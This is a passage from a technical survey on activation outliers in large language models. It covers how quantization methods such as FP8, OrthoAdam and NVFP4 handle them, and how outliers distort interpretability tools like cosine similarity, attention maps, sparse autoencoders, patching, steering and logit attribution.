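*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* proposes the more direct fix of overwriting the large values inside the feed-forward block before its last matrix turns them into massive activations. In LLaMA2-13B, replacing them with the average of the table left perplexity unchanged at 4.355. In LLaMA3.2-3B, it raised perplexity on C4 from 10.8 to 14.4, so the claim that accuracy doesn't suffer is too general. That claim is also hard to reconcile with *House of Cards*, where disabling the five units with the largest values ruined Llama-3-8B. The two studies may have changed different values, and until someone resolves this, overwriting looks riskier than rotation.

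### Training models that round well

Developers who train their own model can try to prevent the outliers from forming. Kaul and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with the OrthoAdam optimizer and modified attention, which made even crude quantization work. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits raised the 1.4-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 13.3 to 13.6, while the standard model's rose to 3,578. With 8-bit quantization and a single scale per tensor, perplexity was 13.5, compared with 45.1 for the standard model.

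The recipe slowed training of the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 from 7.5 to 6 steps per second but did not slow training of the largest model. It needed up to 5% more memory. Unlike rotation or SmoothQuant, it cannot help with a model that has already been trained.

The same recipe leaves few outliers in the residual stream of the 130-million-parameter Llama 2 design, but quantizing with single 8-bit scales still raises its perplexity from 17.3 to 20.9. The model's gated feed-forward blocks may produce large internal values that measurements of the residual stream don't capture. This is a guess, but it would also explain why QuaRot needs an extra rotation inside those blocks.

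### Eight-bit floating point

In 2022, Dettmers and colleagues expected 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8) to work better than int8, but graphics processors couldn't yet compute with them, as newer ones can. The common E4M3 format uses four bits for the exponent and three for the fraction, and represents values up to 448. The gap between neighboring values grows with their size. It is 1/16 between 0.5 and 1, and 32 above 256.

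A large value therefore causes much less rounding error in the small ones. If we rescale Dettmers's ten numbers so that −67 becomes −448 and round them to this format, the mean error is about 0.005, compared with 0.12 for int8. The risk in FP8 is at the ends of the range, where large numbers overflow and small ones round to zero.

Perez, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Training and inference of large language models using 8-bit floating point*, deal with this by giving each table one scale, a power of two that they recompute from the table's largest magnitude during training. They report training and running GPT and Llama 2 models with 111 million to 70 billion parameters without degradation. Their method uses FP8 only for the inputs to matrix multiplications, and 16 bits for the sums and weight updates.

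Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *TWEO*, paint a much darker picture of standard FP8 training. They trained GPT-2 models in which normalization and the final output layer also ran in FP8, and these failed at every size. Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss,

$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathrm{mean}\!\left[\left(\frac{|A^{(l)}|}{\tau}\right)^4\right],$$

where $A^{(l)}$ is the residual stream after layer $l$ of $L$, $\tau$ is 3 and $\lambda$ is 0.01. The fourth power does the work. Take a table of 1,024 tokens and 768 dimensions. A single value of 20 adds about 0.00003 to the loss, which is negligible. A value of 3,000 that persists through all the layers adds more than 12,000, and since the ordinary loss is around 3, training can't tolerate it.

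| Parameters | FP8, standard | FP8 with penalty | 16 bits, standard | 16 bits with penalty | Largest value, standard | Largest value with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 169.81 | 19.26 | 20.04 | 18.68 | 823 | 17 |
| 350M | 127.34 | 15.64 | 16.77 | 15.18 | 24,563 | 19 |
| 774M | 178.66 | 13.89 | 14.78 | 13.79 | 32,361 | 18 |
| 1.6B | 93.28 | 12.58 | 13.84 | 12.39 | 32,889 | 19 |
| 3B | 76.85 | 12.24 | – | – | – | 18 |
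| 7B | 67.12 | 12.02 | – | – | – | 20 |

With the penalty, FP8 raises perplexity by 0.7 to 3.1% where a 16-bit comparison exists, and Liang and colleagues report that training runs 36% faster than in 16 bits. Standard FP8 already fails at 124 million parameters, so this is another failure that doesn't require a large model.

The baselines warrant some caution. The standard 350- and 774-million-parameter runs collapsed even in 16 bits, so their figures come from the best checkpoint. The two largest models have no 16-bit comparison. Perplexity improves by less than 5% between 1.6 and 7 billion parameters, which suggests that the largest models were far from fully trained.

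Liang and colleagues attribute the collapse to values above 448, which overflow in FP8. Computing the scale from the current maximum, as Perez and colleagues do, would prevent this, although a scale based on earlier steps could miss a sudden spike. However, scaling a table so that a value of 32,889 fits into FP8 turns everything below about 0.07 in that table into zero. The two studies also run different amounts of the network in FP8, which alone may account for most of their disagreement.

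FP8 training can also work without the penalty. In a 124-million-parameter model, adding learned keys and values to each attention head lowered the FP8 perplexity from 169.81 to 24.93. Mingjie Sun and colleagues added similar keys and values to GPT-2. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 largely in FP8 with its outliers in place. According to Liang and colleagues, DeepSeek kept the embeddings, the normalization and the output layer in higher precision and gave each small block of a table its own scale.

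### Smaller groups for 4-bit numbers

Small blocks matter even more at 4 bits. They get around the restriction on scales for separate dimensions by splitting the sum over dimensions into groups, rescaling each partial sum before adding it to the total:

$$Y_{ij} \approx \sum_{g}\Delta_{ig}\,\delta_{gj}\sum_{k \in g}\bar{X}_{ik}\bar{W}_{kj}.$$

Smaller quantization groups require more rescaling, so they are worthwhile only if the hardware or software handles the rescaling efficiently. In QuaRot, reducing the group size from 256 to 64 values lowered LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity from 5.98 to 5.88, even though rotation had already dealt with the outliers.

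NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format that NVIDIA built into its Blackwell processors, gives each group of 16 values its own scale. A value's magnitude can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6 times that scale. If −67 sets the scale, every value in its group with a magnitude below about 2.8 rounds to zero, which would include all nine other numbers in Dettmers's row. But a row of 4,096 values has 256 groups, so six outlier dimensions can spoil at most six groups, which hold 90 other values, or about 2% of the row.

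## How outliers mislead interpretability methods

Interpretability researchers usually compare activation vectors by length, angle or variance, all of which depend on squares or products of the vectors' values. A value 1,000 times larger than its neighbors contributes a million times as much to the squared length, so a measure that seems to describe the whole vector may describe only its outliers.

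### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors, and researchers often use it to judge whether a model treats two words as related. Each dimension contributes one term to the sum:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Suppose two 768-dimensional vectors both have the value 60 in one dimension, while their values in the other 767 are unrelated and vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. The products of the unrelated values roughly cancel, so the dot product is about 3,600. Each vector has a squared length of about $3{,}600 + 767 \times 0.3^2 \approx 3{,}669$, so their cosine similarity is about 0.98. Without the outlier dimension, it would be close to zero.

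In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found this effect in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all with 768 dimensions. They compared 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single dimension accounted for more than 99% of the average similarity. The top dimension accounted for 3% in Word2Vec and 11% in GloVe, which are older word vectors that don't come from transformers.

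If the dominant dimensions only added a large constant to every similarity, they would do limited harm, because differences between pairs would still come from the other dimensions. To test this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dominant dimensions and checked how well the new similarities predicted the old ones. In the last layer of XLNet, the new similarities explained only 3% of the variation in the old ones after one dimension was removed. In the last layer of GPT-2, they explained 23% after three were removed. The pairs that had looked most alike were mostly pairs with similar values in a few dimensions.

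The criterion doesn't separate outlier dimensions from massive activations, and both seem to be present. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average similarity between first tokens was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens at other positions. Leaving out the first token would fix that part of the problem, but not the part caused by a dimension that is large at every position.

The remedy that worked best was standardization, which subtracts each dimension's mean $\mu_i$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

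$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Dividing by the standard deviation matters as much as subtracting the mean. If the shared dimension in the example varied around 60 with a standard deviation of 20, subtracting the mean would still leave it with about 85% of the average squared length. Dividing as well would reduce its share to 1/768. Timkey and van Schijndel found that subtracting the mean alone didn't help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions vary a lot.

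Standardization brought the models' similarity scores for word pairs closer to human ratings from four datasets in nearly every layer, except for the early layers of BERT. Earlier studies had suggested that the last layers lose information about word meaning, but after standardization, similarities from those layers matched the human ratings about as well as those from the middle layers did.

### Attention maps

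An attention map shows how much weight each token gives to the others, but a large weight on an attention sink can be mistaken for a large flow of information. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that spike tokens look nearly alike after normalization, so a large weight on one carries little information about the text. It mainly shows how far the head has turned down its own output.

A token's contribution to the attention output also depends on the length of its value vector. A sink with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a token with a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 4 contributes 0.2. Multiplying each weight by the length of the corresponding value vector gives a more informative attention map.

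Deleting the attention sink and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 is simple, but it can exaggerate a head's attention to other tokens. A head that gives 99% of its attention to the sink and 0.8% to a name would then appear to give the name 80%, even though the head is almost inactive. Reporting the sink's share separately and leaving the other weights unchanged is safer. Sinks at punctuation marks need more care because they can hold context from earlier tokens.

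Another option is to retrain the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 trained further to make its attention sparse. Average attention to the BOS token rises after the early layers and stays high in the ordinary model, but is close to zero from layer 5 onward in the sparse one. The resulting attention maps are easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

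### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to split an activation vector into recognizable parts. It learns thousands of directions $d_j$, called features, and rebuilds each vector from a few of them:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j,$$

where most of the strengths $z_j$ are zero. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing, such as a topic or a grammatical role. A *transcoder* is similar, but it predicts a feed-forward block's output from the block's input.

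In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders on ten language models and found that massive activations distort both usual measures of quality. One is the share of variance that the autoencoder reproduces. In the earlier 100-token example, one row of length 2,916 among rows of length 32 held 98.8% of the table's squared length. Such rows point almost the same way in every text, so an autoencoder could reproduce nearly 99% of the variance by capturing only that direction.

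The direction of greatest variance is called the first principal component. If it holds a share $w$ of the variance and the autoencoder reproduces it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{reported error} \approx (1-w) \times \text{error in all other directions}.$$

For Qwen2.5-7B, the reported error was 0.04%, but the error outside the first component was 33%.

The other measure is importance, which is how much the model's predictions worsen when one feature is set to zero. To see whether important features are reproducible, Delisle and Tan trained each autoencoder several times from different random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the direction of a feature from another run. The last column below comes from autoencoders trained with the first component removed.

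| Model | All features shared | 50 most important shared | 50 most important, component removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 47.0% | 47.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 49.0% | 13.0% | 83.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% |
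| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

In most of these models, the features that seem most important are the least likely to recur across training runs, because an autoencoder can build the same long vector in many ways. For example, it can use one feature that points in the right direction with a strength of 2,916, or two features of that same strength tilted 60 degrees to opposite sides, since their sideways parts cancel. The autoencoders in the table limit only the number of active features, to 64, so they allow both solutions, and different runs produce different ones.

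Setting one tilted feature to zero leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled. Here that part has a length of about 2,525, almost 80 times that of an ordinary token's vector. Predictions get much worse, so the feature looks essential. In four of the models, removing only the sideways parts of the top features reproduced 88 to 100% of the damage, which supports this explanation.

The main remedy subtracts the first component, trains the autoencoder on what remains and adds the component back. This also lowered the error in the other directions by 0.8 to 33.9%. For an existing autoencoder, excluding features aligned with the component from the ranking makes 77.5 to 96% of the top 50 recur. A third remedy penalizes large feature strengths. The two tilted features need a combined strength of 5,832, while one aligned feature needs 2,916, so the penalty favors the aligned one. In GPT-2, this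 penalty raised the share of recurring top features from 6.4% to 94.9%.

Part of the instability comes from setting features to zero, which can be as unnatural as setting massive activations to zero. Delisle and Tan also replaced each active feature's strength with other nonzero values it takes in ordinary text. In this test, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features recurred without any correction, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did. The practical effect also depends on the task. When Delisle and Tan trained text classifiers on 20 features from each kind of autoencoder, average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. Massive activations seem to distort scores and rankings more than they reduce the information in the features as a whole.

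### How developers train released autoencoders

Developers have handled extreme tokens in several ways, often without describing the problem as one of massive activations. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) rescales GPT-2's activations to a length of $\sqrt{768}$ before training autoencoders and a kind of transcoder. OpenAI's autoencoders for GPT-2 also center and rescale each token's vector, so a sink can't dominate because of its length.

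Lieberum et al. (2024) released more than 400 autoencoders and a set of transcoders for Google's Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope*. They left out BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens. For the chat model, they also skipped the fixed tokens that precede a user's message, because those tokens have much longer vectors. They divided all activations by one fixed number, but this leaves the outliers just as large relative to everything else.

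Llama Scope (Llama 3.1) and Gemma Scope 2 (Gemma 3) leave out the same special tokens as Gemma Scope. Qwen Scope drops activations of extreme length during training but doesn't specify the cutoff. Delisle and Tan divided each release's error outside the first component by its overall error. A ratio of 1 means that the overall score doesn't understate the error outside the first component.

| Release | Treatment of extreme tokens | Ratio |
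|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 | each vector rescaled | 1.03 |
| Llama Scope | special tokens left out | 1.02–1.06 |
| Gemma Scope | special tokens left out | 1.04–1.56 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | special tokens left out | 1.35–2.20 |
| Qwen Scope, extreme vectors dropped | extreme vectors dropped in training | 1.03–1.09 |
| Qwen Scope, all tokens | extreme vectors dropped in training | 4–220 |

Leaving out special tokens works well for Llama 3.1 but less well for Gemma 3. Owen and colleagues found massive activations at ordinary words in some Gemma 3 models. A list of special tokens wouldn't include those words, which could explain the difference. OpenAI's ratio applies only to the rescaled vectors, and the ratio for GPT-2's original activations is 10.9.

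The two Qwen rows show another risk, which is that an autoencoder trained without extreme vectors can't reconstruct them. When Delisle and Tan trained one this way for GPT-2 and used its output in place of the real activations at every token, perplexity was about 204, compared with 61 for a standard autoencoder. Keeping the original activations at the tokens excluded from training avoids this problem.

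### Patching and steering

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another text. It is a weak test at a token with massive activations, because the replacement is almost identical to the original. The position could matter a great deal even if patching it doesn't change the model's answer.

Outliers can also lead researchers to patch the wrong features. Delisle and Tan chose five of the 50 most important features and patched them to make a model switch between "is" and "are". A patch succeeded only if the model switched when the sentence's subject changed and didn't switch when another noun changed. The table lists the success rates for the original ranking and for the two corrections.

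| Model | Original ranking | Aligned features left out | Component removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |

In Gemma-2-2B, whose original ranking was already reproducible, the rate was 64 to 65% with every method. Correcting the ranking clearly helps in Pythia-1.4B, but the low rates in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B suggest that massive activations weren't the only obstacle.

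Steering adds a fixed vector to the residual stream to push a model's output in some direction. A vector of length 10 turns an ordinary row of length 32 by up to 18 degrees, but a row of length 2,916 by only 0.2 degrees, so steering should barely affect a sink. Outliers could also contaminate the steering vector itself, which researchers often compute by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. If each prompt has 20 tokens and those in one set contain an extra token with a massive activation of 2,500, the difference in that dimension is 125, which could easily swamp the intended signal. These are calculations, not experimental results, but they are a good reason to check a steering vector's largest dimensions before using it.

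### Reading predictions from the last layer

A language model predicts the next token by taking the dot product of the last residual-stream vector, after normalization, with a stored vector for each vocabulary entry. Each dot product is that token's *logit*, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Since the logit is a sum over dimensions, researchers can calculate how much each dimension contributes to it.

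Macocco and colleagues studied outlier dimensions in the last layer of eight models. They had the models predict the next token for 50,000 Wikipedia passages, then set the outlier dimensions to zero.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy without outliers | Different tokens predicted | Different tokens without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
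| Llama3-8B | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo2-13B | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen-14B | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-9B | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| Stable-12B | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Removing randomly chosen dimensions, equal in number to the outlier dimensions, never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. In the first five models, the outlier dimensions favor common tokens such as "the" and "in". When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 outlier dimensions in Pythia-12B, the model predicted just 195 different tokens and was still right 4.7% of the time.

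The outlier dimensions act much like a constant. Even in passages where Pythia-12B chose "States", correctly or not, they added about 5 to the logit of "the", and the other dimensions had to outweigh this. Adding 5 to a logit multiplies a token's odds by about 150. A researcher who looks at only part of the last vector might therefore conclude that it represents "the", when it merely contains a preference the model has in nearly every context. Subtracting each token's average contribution over many texts would remove most of this preference.

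Results from the last layer may also not apply to earlier ones. Most of these dimensions become outliers only near the end of the network, so applying the final prediction step to a middle layer could make rare words look more likely than they would ever be in the model's actual output.

This pattern doesn't hold in every model. Removing the outlier dimensions hardly affects OPT-13B or Gemma-9B, and Stable-12B loses accuracy but predicts fewer distinct tokens. Puccetti and colleagues found the opposite effect in BERT, which predicted common tokens more often without its outlier dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet have almost no influence on predictions. We can't infer what a dimension does from its size, so we have to test each model separately.

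### From small models to large ones

Researchers develop many interpretability methods on small models because the experiments take less compute. In his blog post, Dettmers warns against assuming that the results carry over to large ones. He argues that transformers above about 6.7 billion parameters are effectively a different type of model, with larger outliers, attention concentrated on fewer tokens, and feed-forward blocks that use more of their weights. He says developers can remove about 30% of the weights from smaller language models without severe damage, but well under 5% from larger ones. He describes the post as more speculative than the paper it accompanies.

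He also proposes a way around the cost of large models. Researchers could train models with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, measure the outliers in each, and see how the results of a new method, such as one for interpreting models, change as the outliers grow. Because he found that outliers spread smoothly as perplexity falls, he suggests extrapolating the results to larger models.

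The proposal is more useful than the warning because it calls for measuring outliers instead of inferring them from model size. But it requires small models trained with the same recipe as the large one. Cohere's 52-billion-parameter model predicted text well but had no outlier dimensions under the 2022 criterion, so extrapolating from the perplexity of other models would have wrongly predicted that it had them.

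Small models have this problem too. Clear outlier dimensions formed in a model with 12 million parameters, and cosine similarity fails in models with just over 100 million. Someone who worked only with GPT-2 could have discovered that failure and its remedy.

In the autoencoder results, only 6% of the most important features recur in Pythia-1.4B and 4% in Pythia-6.9B, although the two models are on opposite sides of the supposed threshold. The share falls most between 70 and 160 million parameters, from 47.5% to 13%. The 70-million-parameter model is also affected, since removing the first component raises its figure to 81%. Neither of the two Gemma models has the problem, although one is more than ten times the size of Pythia-160M.

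The claim that outliers make methods that work on small models fail on models above 6.7 billion parameters is therefore an inference from differences in the outliers themselves. It is not based on an experiment that showed such a failure. For autoencoder rankings, the Pythia comparison is evidence against the claim.

There is better evidence that a remedy that works on one model can fail on another. The three LLaMA2 models have massive activations at different tokens, so masking the first token would cover all the massive activations in the 13-billion-parameter model but miss some in the other two. Delisle and Tan measured how much variance the first principal component explains with and without the first token.

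| Model | All tokens | First token left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with BOS | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without BOS | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, with BOS | 76.5% | 66.7% |

The mask works in GPT-2 but fails in Pythia-160M, which is about the same size. It works in the much larger Llama-3.1-8B only if the text starts with a BOS token. In Gemma-2-2B, excluding all special tokens lowers the share to 14.9%, so masking by position alone misses most of the problem in that model.

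The effect of outliers can vary between layers of the same model. In Pythia-1.4B, the first component holds about 93% of the variance in layer 12 but only 11% in the last layer, where 96% of the most important features recur without any correction. Checking a particular model and layer before relying on a mask is easy, since each figure in the table required only about 10,000 tokens of text.
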